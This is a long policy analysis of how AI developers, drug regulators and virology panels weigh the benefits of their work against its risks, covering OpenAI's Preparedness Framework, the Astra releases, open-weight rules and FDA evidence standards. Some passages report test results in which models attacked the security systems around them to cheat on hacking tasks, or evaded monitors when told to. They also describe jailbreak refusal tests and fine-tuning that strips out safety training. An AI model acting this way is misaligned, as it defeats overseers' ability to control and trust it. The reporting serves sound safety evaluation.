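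The same prediction limits how much credit Anthropic can take. If other developers would soon have built models that found the same flaws, Glasswing's contribution is the time it gained. Suppose attackers get a comparable model nine months after the project starts. Users who install a repair in the third month are protected six months before the new attacks begin, but they are exposed to any flaw still open in the ninth month, even though Anthropic reported it long before. The number of repairs completed before attackers get such a model is a much better measure of the benefit than the number of flaws found.

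Even a completed repair prevents an attack only if someone would have exploited the flaw. Part of the credit also belongs to the maintainers who made the repair and to any partner that helped find the flaw.

Glasswing also shows the difference between a benefit and the reduction of a risk that Anthropic created. Digital Watch explains that the improvements that made Mythos better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Keeping the model from the public reduced a danger that came from building it, so the restriction belongs in the assessment of risk. The repairs are a benefit because the flaws were already in the software and attackers could have found them without Mythos. That benefit is probably smaller than the thousands of discoveries suggest.

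The August report puts cyber defence first among Anthropic's benefits, but its main categories of risk do not include cyberattacks by people who misuse the company's models. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may consider such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which would explain why they fall outside a policy on catastrophic risk. But the attacks that Glasswing prevents by repairing flaws would mostly not be catastrophic either. If preventing them counts in Anthropic's favour, any attacks its models make easier should count against it.

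## How other developers and the law treat benefits

Anthropic weighs benefits each time it writes a risk report. A company or regulator could instead set a limit on risk and ignore benefits once a system exceeds it, or consider benefits only when setting the limit.

In the earlier example, an AI system was expected to cause 100 deaths. A fixed limit of ten deaths blocked its release, while a case-by-case comparison allowed it once the developer forecast that it would save 110 lives. Under the remaining design, a regulator that expected medical systems to do unusual good might set the limit for those systems at 50 deaths instead of ten. The system would still exceed the limit, and a more optimistic forecast just before release wouldn't change that, because the regulator had already counted the benefits of such systems when setting the limit.

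The choice depends partly on what "risk" means. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company using the first definition could enter a possible cure and a possible attack in the same assessment. A company using the second would leave the cure out of the measurement, though managers might still consider it when deciding how much risk to accept.

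### OpenAI's fixed limit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed limit for risks of "severe harm", meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Before release, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

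OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It considers the model's capability, the ways it could cause severe harm, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk from other companies' models, but not the model's potential benefits. OpenAI does describe biological capability as a source of "discoveries and cures" as well as weapons. But under the group's criteria, a forecast of cures cannot make up for a weak safeguard, so the criteria require no evidence of benefits.

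OpenAI also leaves benefits out when it chooses which dangers to track. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's safety framework for these criteria.

For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, help from models released since then can't make the next one look harmless. The same date would be a poor baseline for benefits, because a developer that compared its model's medical advice with what patients could find in 2021 would take credit for help they already get from other chatbots.

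OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

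OpenAI wants stronger evidence before it continues training its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as a long-term aim, and its definition of them mentions arguments about risk but not about benefits.

### How benefits can still influence the decision

Benefits can still influence decisions under a rule that omits them. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk but attaches no probability to that phrase, so committee members who expect a model to cure diseases may accept weaker safeguards than they would for a slightly better chatbot. They don't have to record that reason. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the committee's recommendation. A separate committee of the board oversees these decisions.

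The framework also tells the Safety Advisory Group to make its demands as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when two safeguards are equally effective and one blocks less legitimate work. If the less disruptive safeguard is weaker, choosing it is a hidden trade-off between safety and disruption.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. OpenAI doesn't have to discuss benefits when it does this, as Anthropic must when it relies heavily on marginal risk in this way. Yet a company would have little reason to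 weaken a safeguard unless it had drawbacks, such as lost revenue or blocked useful work. OpenAI can therefore act on those drawbacks without having to defend an estimate of them.

Benefits could also affect the limit when OpenAI revises it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical level for hacking. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI was loosening its rules for a valuable product, because it had said in 2025 that it expected to update them before any model reached that level. But a company that revises a limit when a model is finished or nearly finished knows which limits would let it release that model. An outside reviewer would need to see the old and new limits applied to the same test results.

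### The two Astra decisions

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It justified the release by saying that the safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

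OpenAI's evidence concerned safety. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set very hard hacking tasks and gave the models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

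OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release two days later, makes seven points about the model, and none is a benefit claim. One unfavourable point is that Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, and that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

It still takes judgement to decide whether these results are good enough. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the prohibited requests in the hacking tests, and OpenAI relies on other filters and account checks to catch what gets through. *Path to Astra* both describes the safeguards that a model with critical capabilities needs and says that Astra's are sufficient. The public can't tell whether the same results would have been good enough for a less valuable model.

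Benefits had a more visible role when OpenAI decided who could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities. It planned to give access first to a small group of testers, then to more people working in cyber defence, and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Restricted access can deliver part of a benefit without exposing everyone to the full risk. If 1,000 security engineers can use a model to repair widely used software, the value of those repairs is a much stronger reason to give access to the engineers than to millions of strangers.

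Later that month, OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI needed to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful, so OpenAI's explanation did consider usefulness. But in the reasons Beaumont reported, OpenAI did not weigh promised cures or economic growth against the model's failings.

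The delay is some evidence that the limit can stop a commercially valuable release. It was a fairly easy test, though, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI could keep selling while it postponed the improved version. A harder test would be a model that had no adequate predecessor, or one whose problems had no obvious fix.

### Rules in California and the European Union

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company aims to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

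The legal framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the legal framework but would not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. To decide what is acceptable, it considers the scale and probability of harm, the strength of its safeguards, and a margin for error. It mentions the benefits of AI in the introduction but doesn't include them in this test.

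On this account of the rules, a company couldn't excuse an unacceptable risk by promising a cure. But OpenAI uses its own capability levels to decide which risks are acceptable, and nothing in its framework forbids it from considering benefits when it decides. A developer that wanted to release a riskier model could raise the limit instead of arguing for an exception. The framework is also OpenAI's description of its own duties, and a regulator or court could interpret the law differently, so the framework can't establish that every release justified by benefits would be unlawful.

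OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the legal framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. It also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail. For models under the EU's AI Act, it says it will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the justification.

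Regulators could apply the same requirement to benefit claims. If a developer defended a biological model by claiming it would produce a new antibiotic within three years, regulators could require the developer to state in advance that this defence would lapse if no candidate had entered human trials by the second year. If the defence lapsed, the developer would have to restrict the model or find another justification. This would work only if the developer could still restrict the model.

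### Why open weights are the hardest case

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can download, run and modify the model. The developer can publish an improved version later but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose rules for such releases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

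The framework begins by listing 13 benefits of open release in four groups. Outsiders can inspect a model for flaws, and researchers can repeat and extend each other's work. Hospitals or companies can run it on their own premises without sending private data elsewhere. Programmers can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect, and smaller firms and poorer countries depend less on a few powerful suppliers. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the extra risk. They don't estimate the size of any of the benefits, and they say the list alone can't determine whether a developer should release a particular model.

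Tse and colleagues propose rules that combine all three ways of treating benefits. A developer must suspend a release if the model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological weapons. Below that line, the developer should weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit. Benefits also affect where the line is set. Open models can help people build defences, and Tse and colleagues would tolerate more dangerous capabilities in a society better able to withstand them.

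The framework lists better cyber defence both as a benefit of openness and as a source of resilience. A developer that used it to raise the limit and also as a benefit when weighing the release would be double counting. Attackers and defenders can download the weights on the same day, but defenders may need months to find and repair flaws. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that openness reduces the overall risk only if defences spread faster than attackers gain access and models improve. Because the weights can be downloaded worldwide, a limit that suits a well-prepared country may be too loose for others.

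#### Which benefits need full release

A developer that doesn't openly release a model's weights can still let people use the model through its servers, give selected researchers deeper access, or allow approved users to download it. Tse and colleagues say these options preserve many of the benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny.

The benefits of full release should be measured against those of the best restricted version. Comparing full release with keeping the model secret would credit openness with benefits that restricted access could also provide. If 50 vetted laboratories could find the model's important flaws, for example, their work wouldn't be an additional benefit of publishing the weights. Additional benefits might include offline use in a hospital that can't share patient records, and independence from the developer, which no service the developer controls can fully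 provide.

The cost of running large models limits both the harms and the benefits of releasing them openly. Tse and colleagues argue that the most direct misuse of the largest open models is likely to come from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying them takes expensive computers and skilled staff. A rural clinic without that equipment can't run them privately offline either. But one skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, just as one group of programmers can adapt it for a neglected language.

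#### The value of being able to stop

A mistake does more harm when it can't be reversed, even if it is no more likely. In an invented example, an open model would save twelve lives a month for two years, while a version hosted on the developer's servers would save ten. There is a 10% chance that criminals find a way to use either version to kill 100 people a month. The developer could shut down the hosted version after one month of attacks, but attacks using the open version would continue for the full two years.

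| Release plan | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights immediately | 288 | 240 |
| Keep the model on the developer's servers | 217 | 10 |
| Host it for three months, then publish if no attacks occur | 255 | 10 |

Immediate publication saves the most lives but also causes by far the most deaths. Waiting three months would still save all but six of the 288 lives if the model turns out to be safe. A developer that compared immediate publication only with no release would see more lives saved than lost, and might approve it without noticing that a short wait was much better.

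The example assumes that any danger will appear while the model is still on the developer's servers, but it may appear only after release, because attackers can modify open weights in ways that a hosted service prevents. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Some methods for removing dangerous knowledge failed after researchers retrained the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. The framework therefore requires developers to test the model before release by deliberately trying to modify it for harmful purposes. Developers should assess the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make from the weights.

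OpenAI applies a similar principle. It treats releasing a model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment. It also says that if it plans to release the weights, its tests should account for attackers training the model further.

Removing hazardous material from the training data is a promising safeguard. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted harmful retraining much better than models repaired after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Such a safeguard reduces the need to trade benefits against risks, but it is incomplete because a user can still supply the missing information when running the model.

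The framework, which Z.AI helped to write, presents the release of Z.AI's own model GLM-5.3 as a good example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access, including through Z.AI's servers. Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This shows that a company can delay an open release and still complete it, but it doesn't show that the safeguards will last.

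#### Counting benefits after release

Open release also makes it difficult to base credit for benefits on actual results. Tse and colleagues warn that developers can't see how people use downloaded models, which makes misuse hard to detect. Good uses are hard to count for the same reason. A developer may know that people downloaded its model a million times without knowing how many used it, what they achieved, or whether another model would have served them as well.

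Surveys could fill part of the gap. A developer could ask a random sample of hospitals which models they run, what they used before, and what changed. A better study would compare hospitals that adopted the open model with similar ones that used a hosted service. If the results were disappointing, the developer could stop claiming the benefit but couldn't withdraw the weights.

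## How drug regulators require proof of benefit

A company must prove that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the proof and will refuse even a harmless drug if the company hasn't shown a benefit. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, only requires Anthropic to explain whether and why it believes that benefits justify the risks.

### The standard of proof

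American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, quotes the legal definition. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and it must allow qualified experts to conclude that the drug will have the effect its label describes.

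Investigations need a control because patients can improve, or appear to improve, for reasons unrelated to the drug. Some illnesses pass on their own, some people feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may perceive an improvement that hasn't happened. In the strongest designs, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting.

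If 300 of 1,000 patients recover on the drug and 250 of 1,000 recover on the placebo, the drug's benefit is 50 extra recoveries. A drug company that claimed all 300 would make the same mistake as a company that takes credit for every wind farm its mapping software helped to plan. Researchers can measure the baseline in the control group, whereas the sellers of forest offsets had to forecast theirs.

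The company usually pays for the trial, so the rules limit its freedom to pick a flattering result. The company should choose the main measure of success and the method of analysis in advance. By convention, a drug with no effect should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The effect must also be big enough to matter to patients. Even a well-designed trial can fall short if many participants drop out. It can also fall short if side effects reveal who is taking the drug and the result depends on how far patients manage to walk.

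The FDA sometimes accepts a weaker comparison, such as one with the records of earlier patients. The comparison is most convincing when doctors know the usual course of the disease, the two groups are very similar, and the effect is too large for bias to explain.

The FDA has relaxed one part of the standard. In February 2026, BioPharma Dive reported that the agency would generally require one main trial instead of the two it had normally required since the 1960s. Congress had permitted this in 1997, and many drugs had reached the market with a single trial. The company still needs supporting evidence, such as trials of closely related drugs. If its only supporting evidence is early research, the one trial must be highly persuasive.

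Former officials quoted in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) raised concerns about how the FDA had developed and announced the change. Public Citizen, a consumer group, points out that the FDA's leaders predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence. The FDA would not have accepted such an unsupported claim of benefit from a drug company.

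### Weighing the benefit against the risks

After a company proves that a drug has a benefit, the FDA still has to decide whether the benefit outweighs the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes how reviewers examine the severity of the condition, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. For each of these, reviewers record the evidence, its uncertainties, and their conclusions and reasons. They don't combine the benefits and harms into one score, so anyone who reads the published review of an approved drug can see which harms the FDA accepted.

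Existing treatments affect how much risk is acceptable. The FDA may approve a drug with dangerous side effects for a fatal disease that has no other treatment. It is likely to tolerate much less risk when safer drugs are available, or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent an illness. If the benefits outweigh the risks only for certain patients, it can approve the drug for only those patients.

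According to the FDA, a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule, so Anthropic could rely on the same evidence of benefits even if its estimate of the risks rose.

### Approval on a stand-in measure

Some patients will die before a long trial ends. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore offered *accelerated approval*, which takes a drug's likely benefit into account before it is proven. The company first shows that its drug improves a *surrogate endpoint*, a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It may then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

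This is stricter than most advance credit, because the company has to measure an effect before it sells the drug. Only the last step, from a smaller tumour to a longer or better life, is a forecast, but it is an unreliable one. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) notes that the surrogate measures used in cancer trials are only weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life.

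Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, and several studies have examined their outcomes. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) checked whether confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life. Naci and colleagues looked only at survival. *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and Wang, 2023) counted withdrawals.

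| Study | Cancer approvals examined | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | More than five years | 20 showed a benefit, 19 did not, 7 had no results yet |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | To November 2024 | 27 lengthened survival, 30 did not, 33 unknown |
| Parikh and colleagues | 65, from 2009 to 2022 | To 2022 | 15 withdrawn for lack of a demonstrated benefit |

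About half of the 39 drugs with results in the first study helped patients, so these results don't mean that most of the drugs were useless. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a press release from the American Association for Cancer Research, adds that larger or longer trials might find benefits that these trials missed. It also says the study may have overestimated the benefits, since a statistically significant improvement can be too small for patients to notice.

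The FDA gave regular approval to 29 of the 46 drugs, although the researchers found that only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. Liu and colleagues also examined 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval between 2013 and 2023 and found that 19 relied on longer survival. Nearly all the rest relied on surrogates again, and the FDA converted one drug even though its confirmatory trial had failed. Edward Cliff, who led the research, warns that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it grants regular approval, because it is then harder for the agency to withdraw the drug or make the company finish further trials.

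Drugs that don't lengthen survival also tend to keep advance credit for longer. Naci and colleagues found that breast cancer drugs that lengthened survival spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval, while those that didn't spent 36 months, which gave doctors more time to prescribe them. About 31,000 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received one of these drugs early. Together they gained 1,648 years of life, an average of about 19 days each.

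### Aducanumab and the 2022 reform

The best-known dispute over accelerated approval concerned aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, on the grounds that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm a benefit. Medicare then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it had established whether the drug helped patients.

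Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants this approval, and companies must report their progress every six months. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the changes also let the agency withdraw drugs more quickly.

Starting the confirmatory trial early is probably the most useful change. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that these trials finished sooner when companies had begun them before approval. A company also has less reason to hurry once it is earning money from the drug. But an earlier trial can't help if it measures the wrong thing, and these changes don't stop a company from using one surrogate to confirm another.

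### What strict proof costs

Patients can also die because a regulator waits. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access to drugs gave Medicare patients about 76,000 more years of life between 2012 and 2022. They combined the survival gains in trials with the number of patients who took each drug before regular approval. An industry-sponsored study put the gain for the whole country at 263,000 years, though it left out 47% of the eligible approvals.

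The Medicare estimate may be too low because it leaves out younger patients and any survival gains after 2022. But it also leaves out deaths and injuries from side effects, and counts apparent survival gains that may have been due to chance, which could make it too high. The wait might also have been shorter than the researchers assumed, because companies might have finished the final trial sooner if they couldn't sell their drugs before then.

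Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Another 41 produced none, and four appeared to shorten lives. A regulator that refused all early access would have spared patients many useless drugs but also denied them the three that helped most. Counting benefits before they are proven can therefore be worthwhile even when most of the claims fail, if the failures do limited harm. Harm is easier to limit with a cancer drug, which the FDA can withdraw, than with an AI model that might cause a catastrophe.

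In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated which standard of proof would do patients the least harm overall. A regulator can harm patients by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. The usual standard limits an ineffective drug's chance of approval to 2.5%, however deadly the disease. They found that the best limit for pancreatic cancer would be 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it would be 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than usual.

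*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, shows where such figures come from. On a scale where death counts as 1, taking a useless drug causes a harm of 0.07 per patient, based on the side effects of medical treatment in general. The harm of missing out on an effective drug is the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Rejecting a good pancreatic cancer drug is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. The model also includes the harm to other patients from the delay that each extra trial participant adds.

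The limit depends heavily on the share of new drugs that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half do, which gives a limit of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer. If 60% worked, the limit would be 51.2%. If only 10% worked, the same formula would give about 4%, close to the usual limit.

In the model, an effective drug also removes the whole burden of the disease. Real gains are often much smaller. Of the 90 approvals that Naci and colleagues studied, only ten were for drugs that added six months or more to the average patient's life. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best limit would again be about 4%, even if half of all new drugs worked.

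The FDA already accepts part of this argument. Its 2026 draft allows a limit looser than 2.5% in some cases, particularly for deadly diseases without good treatments, and acknowledges that rejecting or delaying an effective drug does harm. The draft also warns that 2.5% may be too loose for a single trial when there is little reason to expect the drug to work.

Even the loose limit for pancreatic cancer applies to the results of a randomised trial with 1,027 patients in each group. The calculation supports accepting less certain measurements when patients are dying. It gives little support to the argument, which some people make about AI, that forecast benefits should count because people will die during a delay.

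### Rentosertib, a drug found with AI

AI developers often cite new medicines as a future benefit of AI, and rentosertib is one of the most advanced examples. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gets worse over time. One of the company's AI systems identified the protein TNIK as a target, and another designed the molecule.

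The trial's early results are encouraging. It measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that it fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, a difference of almost 119 millilitres between the groups.

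However, the trial had only 71 patients, divided among three doses and a placebo, according to GeneOnline. An even split would put about 18 in each group, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages considerably. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug keeps working or helps people live longer.

The next trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico announced the start of the trial in July 2026. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the drug would be the first of its kind "if we outperform the standard of care" and show an effect on the disease itself (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

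For now, rentosertib is a promising candidate, and a developer that counted it as a cure would be claiming a benefit that Insilico itself can't yet claim on the drug's label. Success in the trial would prove that the drug works, but not how much sooner patients got it because of AI. Insilico also used systems built for drug discovery, so its success would be little evidence of the benefits of releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

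### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, so a company can't defend a risky painkiller by saying it may one day prove to cure cancer. A general-purpose AI model has no such label, because the same model can help a doctor with a diagnosis, a student with an essay and a criminal with a fraud. Researchers could still test one use, such as diagnosis, by giving the model to a random half of a group of clinics. A good result would support offering the model to clinics, but it wouldn't justify giving everyone a model that can also write malicious software.

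Drug reviewers also know roughly who will take a drug, and they weigh its benefits and risks for that population. A chatbot's users may include children, programmers and people in a mental health crisis, and a regulator would learn little about any one group from an average across all of them. Chatbots also change faster than drugs, so a developer that ran a 52-week trial like the one for rentosertib would probably have replaced the model before the results arrived.

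Control groups are harder to arrange for the largest promised benefits of AI. In a drug trial, treating one patient doesn't improve the health of another who takes a placebo, at least when the disease isn't infectious. But if AI speeds up scientific research or economic growth, it will also affect people who never use it. Researchers can withhold a model from some clinics and compare the results, but they have no world economy without AI to compare with ours.

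Drugs and AI models differ most in who bears the risk. Most of a drug's side effects fall on patients who hope to benefit from it, whereas an AI model could help someone attack people who never used it or agreed to the risk. Drug regulators do sometimes consider effects on people who don't take the drug. When the FDA assesses opioid painkillers, it considers addiction and overdoses among people who were never prescribed them, and when it assesses vaccines and other drugs against infectious diseases, it considers the effect on transmission.

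For opioids, the agency can draw on records of how people have misused similar drugs. A developer has no such record for an attack that nobody has carried out, and a trial wouldn't provide one. The volunteers in a trial of medical advice are unlikely to include anyone planning to build a biological weapon, so the trial could measure the benefit accurately and still miss the worst risk.

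## Weighing the benefits of dangerous virus research

Unlike most drug side effects, a virus that escaped from a laboratory could harm anyone. Scientists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them accept a small chance of a pandemic in return for knowledge that may later help prevent one. Virologists have debated this trade-off for longer than developers of the most advanced AI have debated the very similar one they face.

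*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and most of it is harmless. The American dispute is about experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. The dispute grew after two teams reported in 2012 that they had created bird flu viruses able to spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough stand-in for humans.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, how officials should judge future proposals. To inform the panel, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, commissioned an assessment of the risks and benefits. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific won the $1.1 million contract,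 according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

### Numbers for the risks, words for the benefits

In January 2016, the study's leader presented the results in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). Gryphon split the risk of an accident into three parts: the probability that someone outside the laboratory becomes infected, the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm that a global outbreak would do. It multiplied these to get the risk, and repeated the calculation many times with different inputs to see how much the answer varied. For example, it estimated that work on past pandemic flu strains was about a tenth as likely (range 0.07 to 0.15) to infect someone as work on seasonal flu, which laboratories handle under looser precautions.

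Theft and sabotage were harder to model, so Gryphon called its analysis of them "semi-quantitative". It estimated that a deliberate act that secretly infected a member of the public would need to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents.

To assess the benefits, Gryphon collected every argument it could find for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists and specialists in vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance. It then compared each benefit with what other kinds of research could provide. Its conclusions are qualitative. For example, some coronavirus experiments are "critical" for developing treatments, while others provide "unique benefits" although "alternative approaches may also be used". Casagrande's summary of the coronavirus work doesn't estimate the number of lives saved or the probability that a treatment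 will result.

One therefore cannot subtract the risks from the benefits. An official who trusts only numbers may give the benefits no weight, while one impressed by the word "critical" may let them justify almost any risk. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) had called for a rigorous, quantitative and impartial comparison of risks and benefits, but Gryphon quantified only the risks.

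Gryphon also used different baselines for risks and benefits. It measured risk as the increase over work with natural strains, and benefits as the gain over alternative research. This is fair when the alternative is to study a natural strain, as it often is. But some alternatives, such as computer modelling, carry no risk of infection. An experiment might be only slightly riskier than work on the natural virus but far riskier than the computer study that could replace it.

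The risk figures were also less certain than they looked. Casagrande warned that nobody can use a virus's behaviour in animals to predict how it will behave in a human population. Gryphon judged that publishing further flu studies would add little risk of misuse, because similar results had already been published. By this reasoning, each publication makes the next one look safer, as with marginal risk in AI.

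Critics could check the numbers in Gryphon Scientific's report. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained of having less than a month to respond to the thousand-page report, so he covered only the chapter on accidents. The report's claims about benefits were harder to dispute this way because they included no calculations to repeat.

Some scientists thought the benefits could never be quantified. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Ronald Atlas of the University of Louisville argued that nobody can predict the breakthroughs that basic research will bring, and that many come by accident. He is right that forecasting a particular breakthrough would be mostly guesswork. But safer research also produces lucky discoveries, so the hope of making one is a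 reason to choose dangerous experiments only if they are especially likely to produce them.

In May 2016, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity met to finalise its advice on gain-of-function research (NSABB, 2016). It concluded that only a small subset of studies were risky enough to need extra review before funding, and that officials should weigh the risks and benefits of each one. It also accepted that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. It did not judge whether gain-of-function research as a whole was worthwhile.

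### The safer-alternative test

Lipsitch and Galvani, both epidemiologists, proposed a stricter way to count the benefits. They started from the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on people, under which an experiment should produce results that are good for society and "unprocurable by other methods". Selgelid (2016) notes in *Gain-of-Function Research* that the code was written for experiments on volunteers. Lipsitch and his co-authors acknowledge this but argue that its reasoning also applies to other risky research. The case for extending the code is strong, because the potential victims of a pandemic, unlike volunteers, can't refuse to take part.

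Lipsitch and Galvani count only the benefits of a dangerous experiment that safer research would not have produced. They also compare the experiment with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, since funders already turn down most proposals that would advance science.

They take a rate of two laboratory infections per 1,000 laboratory-years from American records. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. They put the chance that an infected worker starts an extensive outbreak at 10% or more, so the programme would have at least about a 2% chance of causing one.

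The remaining figures are invented. Suppose such an outbreak would kill a million people, so the programme would cause 20,000 deaths in expectation. Its supporters expect the findings to save 30,000 lives by giving earlier warning of natural pandemics. The safer options carry no risk of an outbreak.

| What the programme is compared with | Lives the alternative would save | Credit left for the programme | Is the credit above 20,000? |
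|---|---|---|---|
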